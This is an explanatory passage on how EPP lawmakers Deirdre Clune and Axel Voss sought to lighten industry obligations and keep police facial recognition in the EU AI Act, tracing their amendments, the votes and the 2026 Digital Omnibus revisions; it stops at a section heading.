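# Deirdre Clune and Axel Voss: the European People's Party's positions on the EU AI Act

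## Who Clune and Voss were and how they could shape the law

Deirdre Clune of Ireland and Axel Voss of Germany negotiated the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act on behalf of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in the European Parliament. Members of two other groups led Parliament's work on the bill, but Clune and Voss could influence it in the negotiations between groups over a common text, where they had the backing of the EPP's 177 members.

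The Act became law in 2024. It places stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) explained when Parliament settled its own version. It bans a few uses outright, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits). It classes a longer list of uses as high-risk, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, or that helps the police. Firms may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Chatbots and software that makes "deepfakes" face a lighter transparency requirement, which is that people must be able to tell that a machine produced what they see. Most other AI faces few new obligations. The Act also sets rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which the original proposal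 did not cover.

### How the bill moved through Parliament

The European Commission drafts EU bills, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have to agree on one text. The Commission sent its proposal for the AI Act to Parliament on 22 April 2021. Two committees shared the lead, internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE). Each had a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiators. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe. Five other committees gave opinions, according to the lead committees' report (European Parliament, 2023).

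The rapporteurs discussed their draft with the committees on 11 May 2022. It used the broadest possible definition of AI and a longer list of high-risk systems, as the title of Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* suggests. Other members could then propose amendments. The committees would vote on the result, and the full Parliament (the plenary) would vote on making it Parliament's negotiating position. Next would come the trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Any agreed text would go back to the plenary and the Council for a final vote.

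Every group without a rapporteur on a bill names a shadow rapporteur. A shadow's job is "to follow progress and negotiate compromise texts with the rapporteur", according to Clune's profile page on the European Parliament's website, *Deirdre CLUNE*. That description is of shadows for committee opinions, but the work on a lead report is much the same. A shadow also tables amendments, advises the group how to vote and usually joins Parliament's team in the trilogue. Clune was the EPP's shadow in IMCO and Voss its shadow in LIBE.

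Most of this power lies in the compromise texts. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), dated three days before the committee vote, shows 22 competing amendments on the definition of an AI system alone, including the rapporteurs' own and those from other committees. Clune and Voss had signed one of them, number 906, with Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian colleague from the EPP. A compromise amendment covering all the definitions came first in the voting order, and if it passed, the 22 would fall without a vote. Had it failed, 906 would still have come up only after six others had lost. Almost every article worked this way. Amendments served as starting positions for negotiation, and a shadow rapporteur who wanted a phrase in the law had to get it into the compromise.

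Some phrases did get into the draft law. Voss had proposed a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. In it he urged companies to use AI to help reach carbon neutrality and asked for a "predictable and proportionate environment for low-risk industrial solutions". The text that the European Parliament published after the committee vote includes that passage almost word for word, but without his description of AI as "well-developed and ready-to-use". This is a modest win, because recitals guide how courts and authorities read a law but impose no duties of their own.

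### Why the EPP had to be heard

Both rapporteurs came from other groups, and the EPP mattered to them mostly for its votes. Their two groups held 242 of the 705 seats in March 2024, according to figures in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page on the final vote from HowTheyVote.eu, a website that publishes Parliament's roll calls. Adding the Greens and the Left brings that to 351, two short of a majority of all members, and the Left mostly voted against the final law. So the rapporteurs needed either the EPP or many votes from further right.

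The rapporteurs also wanted more than a bare majority, which gave them a reason to make concessions to the EPP, the largest group. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* reports that, on the eve of the committee vote, Benifei said Parliament needed a strong majority in plenary to enter the talks with a "strong and clear mandate".

The EPP could also influence the bill through committee opinions. Three committees had associated status, which gives an opinion committee a stronger say than usual, and EPP members drafted the opinions of two of them. Maydell wrote the one for industry and research, and Voss the one for legal affairs.

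Voss had been working on AI policy for some time before the Act reached committee. He was rapporteur of Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age, whose report was a general statement of policy with no legal force. The report drew many amendments, and one volume of them, the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), runs up to number 1,108. The special committee adopted the report on 22 March 2022.

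Voss brought ideas from his earlier report into the debate on the Act. When the two lead committees discussed the amendments on 30 June 2022, he suggested a European council for AI that could involve the national authorities, an idea already in the report. He also wanted the definition of AI to exclude certain static algorithms, and he supported regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which firms can test systems), which he thought would supply the data needed for training. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, wanted the definition to be as broad as possible so that harmful practices could not escape the rules. Agence Europe reported the exchange in *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments to protect fundamental*.

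Clune left Parliament in 2024. Voss stayed, and took part in the revision of the Act in 2026.

### The amendments of June 2022

Members tabled so many amendments that the committees spent most of a year working through them. Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) put the total at more than 3,300, after the deadline was extended to 1 June. Agence Europe reported "some 3,000".

Parltrack, an independent site that collects Parliament's records, lists 491 of these under Voss's name, roughly one in seven (*Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)*). It lists 363 under the name of Svenja Hahn, the German liberal who shadowed the file for Renew Europe (*Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*).

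The number somewhat overstates how much he proposed. Parliament counts every change to every line separately, so deleting the eight items of a single list in Article 2 counts as eight amendments. One proposed rewording of a recital appears twice, under two consecutive numbers. Two more amendments only add a mention of the opinions of the European Central Bank and the EU's data protection authorities. A high count suggests that a member went through the text thoroughly, but it is poor evidence of influence.

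The European Parliament's voting list shows that Clune and Voss both signed nearly ninety amendments from Article 1 into Article 7. This part of the law includes its scope, its definitions, its bans and the test for what counts as high-risk. It is reasonable to guess that Clune also signed Voss's other 400 or so amendments, on the later articles, the recitals and the annexes, but this has not been established. The signatures also don't show who drafted the amendments.

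Maydell signed all but ten of the amendments in that stretch. Nine of the ten concern emotion recognition, the identification of people by their faces or other bodily features, or police work. Only Voss and Clune signed those nine. Clune put her name to the policing demands just as Voss did, though in the meetings Voss, the civil liberties negotiator, may have handled policing while Clune, the internal market negotiator, handled industry.

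Clune and Voss did not speak for every EPP member. Members of their own group proposed seven of the 22 definitions of AI, so six EPP proposals competed with theirs. Other groups also wanted many of the changes they proposed. Clune, Voss and Maydell tabled the same wording for the definition of a "user" of AI as members of the conservative ECR group, the liberals and the Greens. They shared one amendment with Benifei and other Socialists, and another with the two rapporteurs. An EPP amendment is therefore not enough to credit the EPP with a change, because other groups may have proposed it too.

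### Three votes on the whole text

The two committees adopted the compromise on 11 May 2023 by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists Clune among the 26 EPP members who voted in favour. Two Swedes, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, voted against, and the German Andreas Schwab abstained. Kokalari and Tobé had wanted much less regulation than Clune and Voss. With a third Swedish colleague, they had proposed deleting all of Article 7, which lets the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses.

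Voss is missing from the roll call, probably because he was a substitute, and substitutes vote only when a full member of their group is away. Minutes from the European Parliament (2022) list him as a substitute at the June 2022 debate. In the EPP Group's statement from the day of the vote, *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023), he called the Act "the right step" but complained that some people took a "fear-driven approach" to AI, which stifled its opportunities, and that European industry was still not getting the chance it needed to keep up with the United States or China. He wanted flexible rules and less paperwork for small firms and start-ups.

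Clune sounded much happier in the same statement. She called the law a world first that could become the global standard in practice. She was "extremely pleased" that the text included her group's proposal on foundation models, the name then in use for general-purpose models, and said the EPP had wanted clear rules for them from the start. Parties use press statements to claim credit, so hers is weak evidence that the EPP was responsible. But the Commission had not asked for these new duties, so her support for them does show that she, at least, was not trying to keep the law as small as possible.

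The plenary vote followed on 14 June 2023, with 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists more than two dozen separate votes before the final one, ten of them on Article 5, which sets out the banned practices. The EPP's attempt to let the police use live facial recognition failed that day, as The European Conservative's *Biometric surveillance ban upheld as EU Parliament adopts AI Act* reported. The overall totals do not show how the group split on the final text, or how Clune and Voss voted. The first trilogue took place the same evening, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*.

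Nine months later, on 13 March 2024, Parliament approved the text agreed in those talks by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu, 153 EPP members voted for it, one voted against, four abstained and 20 did not vote. Group totals don't show how individual members voted, but because only one EPP member voted against, it is very unlikely that either negotiator did.

By March 2024 the EPP could no longer have defeated the Act on its own. If all 153 of its members who voted yes had voted no, the law would still have passed, by 370 to 199. This calculation is crude, since a text the EPP hated would probably have lost other votes on the right as well. The group's best chance to change the law had come earlier, while the rapporteurs were still putting a majority together and did not know how large it would be.

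The EPP Group published Clune's reaction to the final law in *World's first rules governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the day after the vote. The statement calls her "lead lawmaker for the drafting" of the Act, though that role belonged to Benifei and Tudorache. She said the Act was perhaps the most significant legislation to come out of Parliament in five years. A risk-based approach had always been fundamental for her, she said, but AI could not be allowed to grow "in an unrestricted and unfettered manner", and companies would be accountable for what they develop. She highlighted the transparency rules for large language models, the labelling of deepfakes and the ban on scraping images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. She also asked European leaders to do far more to promote AI in education, healthcare and the fight against climate change.

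## Lighter obligations for industry

Many of the amendments that Clune and Voss tabled in June 2022 would have reduced the Act's obligations for companies that build or use AI. They argued that documentation, testing and outside assessment cost a company money whether or not its product could hurt anyone, and that a start-up has far fewer people than Google to do the work. Applying these duties to harmless software would therefore add costs without making anyone safer. The EPP Group later summarised this position as "Don't fear AI, but regulate risks".

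Clune and Voss also thought regulators should consider what people lose when a useful system stays off the market. Two amendments listed on Parltrack would have made the Commission weigh a system's benefits (1533) and the "opportunity costs of not using the AI system" (1534) before adding it to the high-risk list.

The other argument for lighter obligations rests on existing law. A recital that Voss proposed (612) begins "AI systems do not operate in a lawless world" and cites data protection, product liability, anti-discrimination and medical device law. A company that makes insulin pumps, for example, already has to satisfy an outside assessor that the pump is safe. If the AI Act requires a second set of files on the same pump, the company does the work twice, perhaps under rules that don't quite match.

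### Which software counts as AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software that uses any technique listed in Annex I and generates outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. Read literally, the statistical entry applies to a lot of ordinary software.

Amendment 906 replaced this with wording from the OECD's definition, which many governments use. It describes a "machine-based system" that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Voss also wanted to remove everything except machine learning from Annex I (amendments 3015 and 3020), and to distinguish AI from "more classic software systems" such as logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating how likely an outcome is (357).

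These amendments don't fit together very well. The OECD's wording covers models that people build by hand as well as machine learning, so Amendment 906 alone might not have narrowed the law much. The other amendments did narrow it, so a bank could have left the Act's scope by scoring credit with logistic regression, an older method that banks have long used. The choice of method makes no difference to the person the bank turns down. Vitanov had this kind of escape in mind when he asked for a broad definition.

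Amendment 906 also dropped "content" from the list of outputs, five months before ChatGPT came out. Clune and Voss probably didn't mean to exclude systems that generate text or images, because their Amendment 925 defined general-purpose AI to include audio and video generation.

The final Act uses a definition close to one that the OECD revised in late 2023. The definition keeps "machine-based system" and restores "content", and the Act's recitals include logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI. The EPP negotiators got the international alignment they wanted, but failed to limit the definition to machine learning.

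### When a sensitive use is high-risk

Under the 2021 proposal for the Act, any system meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. This rule was easy to apply, but it arguably covered trivial tools, such as a program that only sorts CVs by language.

Under Amendment 1436, a system for a listed use would be high-risk only if it made a "final decision" that put people's health, safety or fundamental rights significantly at risk. The provider would make that assessment (Amendment 1445).

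Two more amendments would exempt some systems from high-risk requirements. Amendment 875 would lift all the high-risk rules for systems that businesses sell to each other and that "do not directly impact natural persons". Software that predicts when a factory's conveyor belt will need repair would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover software that controls the pressure in a water network, which affects people directly only if it fails. Under amendment 1569, a system could be exempt from some or all of the requirements if fail-safes or other countermeasures had "sufficiently eliminated or mitigated" its risks. The amendment does not specify who would decide this, and the requirements it could lift include the risk management system that a firm would need to assess those risks.

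### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a program reads 500 applications for a job, scores each one and gives a human recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter decides whom to invite.

Under the 2021 proposal the program is high-risk. Annex III covered AI for recruitment, "notably" for screening or filtering applications, and nothing else mattered.

Under Amendment 1436, a system that ranks job applicants is not high-risk, because the recruiter makes the final decision. This seems inconsistent with Voss's own rewrite of the hiring entry in Annex III (3105), which covers systems that "make or materially influence" hiring decisions, as a ranked list surely does. But if 1436 had been adopted, being listed in Annex III would no longer have been enough to make a system high-risk, so the words "materially influence" would have had no effect.

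The objection to 1436 is that software can decide an outcome even if it only gives advice. If the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the software has in practice rejected the other 480. The Commission's draft already warned of "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, and Voss's amendment to that passage (1834) kept the warning.

Opponents could also object that providers would classify their own systems. A provider saves money by judging its system harmless, and under 1436 it would not have had to tell anyone. The EPP side could answer that authorities can still check systems and punish violations, and that an employer who discriminates breaks the law with or without software. That answer is weaker than it seems, because rejected applicants rarely learn that software ranked them, let alone why.

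Parliament's 2023 text kept a filter but changed the test. A system for a listed use was high-risk if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, regardless of who took the final decision. A provider that thought its system harmless had to notify the national authority, which had three months to object. A provider that sold a misclassified system before that deadline could face a fine. The ranking program would very probably have counted as high-risk. Parliament also took up wording from Voss's introduction to Annex III (3046), which said that the listed systems "stand for critical use cases".

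Article 6(3) of the final Act also exempts systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It names four situations:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

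The ranking program is still high-risk, as it was in the Commission's 2021 proposal, even if its vendor calls ranking preparatory. The same article makes any Annex III system that profiles people high-risk, and scoring applicants on their personal data is profiling. The tool that sorts CVs by language can probably be exempted. A provider that uses the exemption has to write down its reasons and register the system, but it no longer has to notify an authority and wait.

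The filter therefore exists partly because of what Clune and Voss asked for. The criterion they proposed was dropped. It was a poor one because it depended on who makes the decision and ignored how much the software influences it.

Other members wanted to require organisations that use a high-risk system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first use, the organisation would have to work out whom the system affects, what harm it could do them and how to prevent it. Parliament's 2023 text required this of almost every deployer of a high-risk system. Voss had proposed a narrower duty. Users would assess the system's adverse effects to the extent that they controlled it (2053), and could reuse parts of the assessment that data protection law already requires (2065).

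Article 27 of the final Act requires the full assessment mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses software to rank job applicants has to do one, but an ordinary private employer doesn't. Under 1436, neither would have had to do any assessment. The filter also reduces the number of assessments, because only high-risk systems require them.

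### Oversight, paperwork and fines

Voss also wanted to lighten the requirements for systems that remain high-risk. The Commission had proposed requiring that people be able to oversee every such system effectively while it is in use. Amendment 1811 limited this requirement to cases where oversight is proportionate to the risk and technical safeguards are not enough. Amendment 1847 added that, outside biometric identification, the law should not require a human to review every decision, and that "full automation" should be possible.

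This is reasonable in part, since a human who can override an automatic brake may make it less safe, and 1811 mentions cases where oversight could compromise safe functioning. But the combination with 1436 is uncomfortable, because a system that advises a human would escape the high-risk rules on the grounds that a human decides, while a system that decides alone would fall under those rules but could run without a human checking each case. The final Act has no exception for systems with good technical safeguards, but it does require oversight to be commensurate with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which is close to another of Voss's amendments (1819).

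He proposed deleting all thirteen items that a provider's quality management system must cover and relying instead on systems that firms already run under sector law or international standards. He also wanted providers to keep their documents for three years instead of ten. The final Act keeps the thirteen items and the ten-year period, though firms may include the items in a quality system that sector law already requires.

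Voss also proposed cutting the Commission's maximum fine for banned practices from €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover to €20 million or 4% (2833). For most other breaches he proposed €10 million or 2%, half the Commission's figures, and only for gross negligence (2847). The final Act set the maximum at €35 million or 7% for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, with no requirement of gross negligence. Under the Act, small firms pay at most the lower of the two amounts, while other companies face the higher. Voss's clause for small firms set a ceiling of 1% of turnover but ended with "whichever is higher", which could have exposed a tiny start-up to the full €10 million.

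Some of Voss's amendments were stricter than the Commission's text. He wanted providers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, where the Commission allowed 15 days (amendment 2662), and he wanted authorities to be able to inspect high-risk systems unannounced (2675). But he also wanted to end authorities' access to source code (2687).

### Products under their own safety law

Existing safety laws already cover many products that contain AI, and the Act treats these products in two ways. For products in Section A of the relevant annex, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, the requirements apply only indirectly, in that the Commission must take them into account when it next writes rules under that sector's law.

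Voss wanted medical devices in Section B. Amendments 532 and 533, which are nearly identical, added the two EU regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests to the recital on Section B products. Amendments 3032 to 3034 removed both regulations from Section A, and 3038 to 3041 inserted them in Section B. Device makers would have had one regulator and one set of rules. But device law barely covers AI problems such as biased training data, and patients would have had to wait for the Commission to add the missing rules. The final Act kept medical devices in Section A.

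A narrower definition of "safety component" would also have helped manufacturers, because AI that serves as a safety component can make an ordinary product high-risk. The Commission's definition covered any part that fulfils a safety function *or* whose failure endangers people or property. Amendment 982 would have required a "direct and critical" safety function, one whose malfunction endangers people or property. Lawmakers did not accept this narrower definition in 2024.

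### Sandboxes and start dates

The 2021 proposal allowed member states to set up regulatory sandboxes but did not require it. Amendment 2288 would have required every country to open several, six months before the Act began to apply. Access would have been free apart from exceptional costs (2312), and firms that followed the supervisors' guidance in good faith would have faced no enforcement action (2315). Sandboxes are one of the clearer successes among the 2022 demands. The final Act requires at least one per country, rather than several, and protects participants who act in good faith from administrative fines.

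Voss also asked for more time before the Act applied. The Commission had proposed 24 months after entry into force. Amendment 3002 would probably have raised this to 48 months, but Parltrack runs the old and new figures together as "248 months", so 28 is also possible. Another amendment (3009) would have extended the transition period if the Commission was late in asking the standards bodies to write harmonised standards, the technical specifications that firms can follow to show that they comply.

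He was right about the danger, but the clause would not have helped. The Commission sent its request in 2023, before the Act became law, and the standards bodies caused the delay that followed.

### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Arba Kokalari, who had voted against the committees' text in 2023, became IMCO's co-rapporteur, giving the EPP one of the two leading posts. Her counterpart in LIBE was Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, and Voss again negotiated for the EPP in that committee.

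Kokalari argued much as Clune and Voss had. She said in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* that Europe should make AI easier to use and "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". The two committees backed their position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, so by then support for lighter obligations extended far beyond the EPP.

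Delaying the rules was the easiest part to agree on. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made the burden heavier than lawmakers had expected. One clause under negotiation, which appears in the European Parliament's *Co-Rapporteurs Package proposal* (2026), would have started the high-risk rules six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that enough support for compliance was available. Like amendment 3009, it tied the start to whether firms had what they needed. Members of Parliament preferred fixed dates, which firms can plan around.

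The final dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). These dates fall 40 and 48 months after the Act entered into force. If amendment 3002 did mean 48 months, manufacturers got exactly the time Voss had asked for in 2022. Software that ranks job applicants has another 16 months before it must meet the Act's requirements, and a version already on the market by December 2027 is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The deadline for national sandboxes also slipped by a year, to August 2027, although some people had wanted sandboxes to open before the rules applied.

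The 2021 proposal reserved its special treatment for "small-scale" providers, meaning micro and small enterprises. Voss wanted to include medium-sized firms and start-ups too, and the 2024 Act did so. The Omnibus extends several of these measures to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category but have fewer than 750 employees. The aim is to keep growing firms from suddenly facing the full rules for large enterprises.

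The narrower definition of a safety component also returned. Under the new recitals, AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features that assist the user, improve performance or add convenience don't qualify, provided, according to Parliament's summary, that their failure would not endanger health or safety. Part of the Commission's second test therefore remains, and the change is smaller than amendment 982 would have made.

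Parliament or the Commission had wanted to relax two obligations more than the final law did. The 2024 Act obliges companies to make sure that their staff understand AI well enough. Under the position that the European Parliament (2026) took in March, governments and the Commission would only have encouraged this. The final text still requires companies to act, but only to "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that negotiators also restored a duty on providers to register systems in the EU database. This matters most for providers that use Article 6(3) to exempt systems from the high-risk rules, since without registration outsiders would have little chance of knowing which systems were exempt.

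The hardest dispute was over products, and it reopened the question Voss had raised with medical devices. Kokalari told Agence Europe that Parliament had wanted to "transfer 12 pieces of legislation to sectoral law". This would have emptied Section A, which contains twelve laws. The Council did not agree, and only machinery moved to Section B.

Machinery makers will still face AI rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will go into the machinery law. Voss seems to want fewer requirements than that. In the EPP Group's *Agreement reached simpler AI rules and stronger safeguards*, he called for "generally avoiding any additional requirements for AI in sector-specific legislation". This goes beyond the argument against regulating a product twice. If the AI Act defers to sector law, and sector law then adds no requirements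 for AI, some risks may fall under neither.

For products still in Section A, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where the law governing the product already gives equivalent protection. This addresses the complaint about duplication more precisely than moving whole laws out of Section A would, but companies have to wait for the Commission to act.

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the machinery deal. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer at up to €600,000 in the first year. That is a lobby's upper estimate, so the usual saving is presumably lower. DIGITALEUROPE also complained that medical devices, which Voss had tried to move in 2022, still face both sets of rules. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, told IAPP that the changes were "positive" but "minor steps".

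## Police use of biometric identification

Clune and Voss also wanted the police to keep live facial recognition in public places, which most of Parliament meant to ban. Cameras in a station, for example, film everyone who walks past, and software turns each face into a set of measurements and compares it with those of people on a watch list. When two sets are close enough, an officer gets an alert. EU law calls this "real-time" remote biometric identification. It calls the same search on stored video "post" identification and sets separate rules for it.

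The Commission's 2021 proposal banned live identification by the police except to search for victims of crime, prevent attacks and other threats to life, or find suspects. The main dispute was over whether the ban should have any exceptions, which the EPP supported and its opponents rejected.

### The EPP's case

In the EPP Group's statement of 11 May 2023, Voss said he wanted the police to be able to use biometric recognition to search for victims of crime "such as missing children", to prevent imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, and "in criminal investigations". The third use is much broader than the first two, which are emergencies. Voss did not say how serious a crime had to be, though his amendments did set a minimum.

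The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) records other EPP members making the case at more length a month later, on the eve of the plenary vote. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. The figure is a good argument for speed, but it covers only children who died, so it doesn't show how many a camera search would have saved. Javier Zarzalejos of Spain complained that opponents kept bringing up China to silence the debate, and said the EPP was asking for specific exceptions under the rule of law. Several colleagues added that a court would have to approve each use.

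Clune and Voss both spoke in that debate, and neither mentioned biometrics.

The EPP's case is strongest when police are looking for a single missing child. The software searches for one face at a few stations for a few hours. If there is a false alarm, an officer approaches a family and finds the wrong child, which is unpleasant but does little harm.

### The case for a full ban

Opponents worried mostly about how the cameras could be used once they were in place. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens, asked colleagues to picture the worst politician in their country with "a remote control to such spying". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said the Russian authorities had used facial recognition to seize people in the metro for political reasons, and that they too had acted under criminal laws. The safety of an exception for crime therefore depends on how a country defines crime.

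Patrick Breyer, another German in the Greens' group, argued that the exceptions would make the ban ineffective. Courts are looking for thousands of people at any time, so the police would always have a lawful reason to keep the cameras running. This is a strong objection to the exception for suspects, but a much weaker one to a search for one child, which ends when somebody finds the child.

Breyer also said that up to 99% of the resulting suspicions are false. Even fairly accurate software can produce that figure when very few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, and the software correctly identifies the one wanted person among them but wrongly matches one in a thousand of the others with somebody on the list. The police get about 100 false alerts and one correct one, so about 99% of the alerts are wrong, although the software judged 99.9%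 of the faces correctly.

Benifei, the Socialist rapporteur, said that the cameras had no proven security benefit but proven risks of abuse, discrimination and inaccuracy, especially for women, people who are not white, and children. If he was right, the software is especially inaccurate for children, the group the EPP most wanted to use it to find.

Vitanov, the Bulgarian Socialist, told a story about soldiers who got past a Pentagon detection system by turning somersaults or hiding under cardboard boxes. He concluded that people who want to hide will manage it and the innocent will suffer. But the software in the story detects human beings, which is a different task from recognising a face. His point about hiding also doesn't apply to a lost child, though it might apply to an abductor.

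Opposition also came from the right. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, opposed both live and recorded identification because he thought exceptions for terrorists and missing children would gradually extend to other suspects.

### What Clune and Voss proposed in 2022

Their June 2022 amendments went further than the Commission's exceptions. Parltrack runs deleted and inserted words together, so some of the changes are clear only when compared with the Commission's text.

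Voss and Clune did not change the first purpose, the search for victims, including missing children. The second purpose in the Commission's text was to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. Amendment 1266 added threats to health and to critical infrastructure, such as the power supply. It also seems to have deleted "imminent", since the "and" it adds makes sense only without that word. Voss still spoke of "imminent threats" when he defended the exceptions in 2023.

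Amendment 1280 changed the third purpose in two ways. The Commission would have let the police look for a perpetrator or suspect, while the amendment referred to any "natural person" whom the police need to find for an investigation, a prosecution or the enforcement of a sentence, which could include a witness. The Commission's text also covered only the 32 types of crime on the European arrest warrant list, if they carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison under national law. The amendment kept these and added "other specific offences" with a maximum of at least five years.

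That second group could be large. In Germany ordinary theft is punishable by up to five years in prison, so German law could in principle have allowed live facial recognition to find a shoplifter. A judge would probably have refused, because the amended text still required the authorising body to find each use necessary and proportionate. But amendment 1240 appears to have removed the words "strictly necessary" from the ban itself, which would have made a refusal somewhat harder to justify.

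The amendments' procedural rules were a little stricter than the Commission's. The amendments and the Commission's text both required prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, but let the police start without it in urgent cases. For those cases, the Commission's text provided only that the police could request authorisation during or after the use. Amendment 1373 required them to request it "without undue delay" and to stop at once if it was refused. Amendment 1391 added a duty to report on authorisations.

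Two changes to definitions probably widened the ban. Amendment 1075 extended the definition of law enforcement to work that others do on behalf of the police, which would cover a security firm running the cameras for them. Amendment 1068 made clear that a public place can be privately owned, like a shopping centre. The final Act includes both changes.

Amendment 401 dealt with one-to-one checks, which compare a face with a single stored image instead of searching a list. A passport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, and a phone compares a user's face with its owner's. The amendment's text placed such checks outside the whole Regulation, but as a recital it could not have exempted them by itself. The final Act excludes them from its rules on remote biometric identification, but not from all its other rules.

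Amendment 2217 covered more than facial recognition. The Commission's proposal let a national authority approve, in exceptional cases, a high-risk system that had not yet completed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Amendment 2217 allowed the police to start using such a system without this approval and apply for it afterwards, if public security or an imminent threat to life made the use urgent. Article 46 of the final Act contains this provision almost word for word, but also extends the power to civil protection authorities and requires the results to be discarded if approval is refused.

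The Commission proposed requiring biometric identification systems to log when they were used, which database they searched, which images produced a match and who checked it. Amendment 1779 deleted all of these requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the EPP's promise of tightly controlled use. A court would have needed these records to check whether the police had kept to an authorisation. The final Act kept the requirements.

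### Two defeats in Parliament

The committees held a separate vote on the biometric ban on 11 May 2023. The rapporteurs had expected a close result, but the ban passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*.

The ten votes against the ban are surprisingly few. The European Parliament's roll call lists 29 EPP members voting on the whole text that day. If the same people took part in both votes, at least 19 of them abstained on the ban or supported it. This fits the account in *EU moves closer to first AI Act*, from the University of Technology Sydney, that the group gave way once it was clear that it lacked a majority. The article also credits Reclaim Your Face, a civil society campaign for a blanket ban.

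As a concession to the EPP, the committee text allowed police to search recorded footage in cases of serious crime, with a judge's permission. Other groups thought this settled the matter, so they were surprised when the EPP tabled new amendments on live identification before the 7 June deadline, as Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported.

Benifei thought the EPP had broken its word, and Clare Daly, an Irish member of the Left, accused the group of "reneging on the hard hours of negotiation". In the debate, Lagodinsky asked Andreas Schwab of the EPP whether it was right to stab his own negotiators in the back. Schwab replied that the EPP had asked for separate votes from the start, and that many members well outside the group wanted them too.

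The known terms of the deal give Schwab some support. The technology site Rocking Robots reported that the EPP had promised to avoid "key" votes, those that could lead it to withdraw its backing from the whole bill. On a narrow reading, the group could force a vote on biometrics as long as it was willing to lose and still back the Act. Lagodinsky's question suggests he thought Clune and Voss had accepted the compromise and their group had then overruled them. Clune and Voss did not mention biometrics in the debate, which fits this account, but they may have left the subject to colleagues.

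The new amendments were narrower than those of 2022. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban* describes them as a return to the Commission's exceptions after the committee defeat. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, list three exceptions: searching for missing people, preventing a terrorist attack, and detecting criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. EPP members described the amendments differently. Schwab told the plenary that the group wanted only two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism. Geoffroy Didier of France included people wanted for any offence that carries at least three years in prison.

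Parliament rejected all of them on 14 June. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso give the result as 335 to 235 in favour of the ban. That was probably the vote on amendments 220 to 223, which HowTheyVote.eu lists as a single vote. These were the committees' amendments removing the Commission's three exceptions from Article 5(1)(d), so a vote in favour was a vote for the ban. HowTheyVote.eu also lists a separate vote on the first part of amendment 801, a new article after Article 5, which was presumably the EPP's. A recital proposed by the EPP, stating that the benefits of live identification could outweigh the risks in extraordinary cases, lost by 233 to 327.

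It is unclear how Clune and Voss voted on these amendments, or how many EPP members broke with the group. But Schwab was right that the demand had supporters outside his group, because the EPP had 177 members and at least 58 of the 235 votes must have come from elsewhere.

### How the exceptions came back

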